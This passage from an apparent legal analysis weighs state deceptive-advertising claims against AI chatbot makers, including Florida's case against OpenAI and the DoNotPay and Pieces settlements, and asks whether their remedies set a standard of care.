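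A deception claim also avoids much of the argument over Section 230 and the First Amendment. It concerns the company's own marketing rather than the chatbot's replies, and the Constitution does not protect misleading advertising. The state also does not have to separate ChatGPT's effect on a suicidal user from everything else in that person's life.

Florida can seek penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and "wilful" includes cases where the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive. If a court counted one violation for each of a million users, the maximum would be $10 billion. A judge would be unlikely to award that much, but the possibility gives the state a strong position in settlement talks.

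The main difficulty is that companies often describe safety in vague terms. Pieces advertised a number, which an auditor can check. OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" is closer to an expression of values, and a judge may find it too vague to mislead anyone. "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" falls in between. Florida can point to dangerous replies to teenagers, while OpenAI can argue that "helps" promises only some protection and that it provided some.

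Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" is closer to DoNotPay's slogan. OpenAI has many test scores to support the description, but the British medical trial suggests that a model's exam results may not reflect how well it advises ordinary people.

Private claimants get less help from these laws. Garcia had to allege actual damages. In California, only public prosecutors can require an advertiser to substantiate a claim, so a private claimant must prove that the claim was false or misleading. A state's victory could still help injured families by making internal records public.

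### Do the remedies set a standard of care?

The settlements and requests have several remedies in common.

| Remedy | Agreed or usual | Demanded in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | DoNotPay needs evidence before it compares itself with a professional | Eight states want court-ordered safeguards |
| Audits | Pieces may use an outside auditor instead of explaining its metrics | Florida wants third-party guardrails |
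| Reporting | DoNotPay had to warn past subscribers, and Pieces must warn its customers | Florida wants OpenAI to tell parents what data it collects |
| Retention | FTC orders usually require companies to keep records of advertising and complaints | 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve materials about one incident |

The two American settlements mostly set a standard for what companies say about safety. DoNotPay could comply by dropping its slogan without improving its documents, and Pieces could comply by defining its error rate without reducing it. Neither settlement specifies how many test conversations a careful company should run or what failure rate is acceptable.

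A settlement binds only the company that signs it. Companies often settle because it costs less than a trial, so a settlement is poor evidence that the conduct was careless, and judges often keep settlements from juries for that reason. A published order can still put other companies on notice. For example, a developer that advertised in 2026 that its chatbot was "as good as a therapist", without testing the comparison, could not easily claim that it had no warning.

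These cases may discourage companies from publishing test results. Pieces got into trouble over the error rate it advertised, and a competitor that only called its product "highly accurate" would have given Texas less to check. Regulators can reduce this risk by accepting bad results that are honestly reported and objecting only when good results lack support. The Pieces settlement does this reasonably well, because it lets the company keep advertising its error rate if it explains what the rate means.

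Remedies that change the product could have more influence on negligence law, because one company's settlement can change what other companies do. Levy reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to stronger protections for children as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state, then quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar measures. If OpenAI accepted mandatory tests of long conversations and other developers followed, an injured user could cite those tests as industry practice against a company that had not run them. OpenAI says it wants rules for the whole industry and "not just one company", which is a fair objection to making safety policy through lawsuits.
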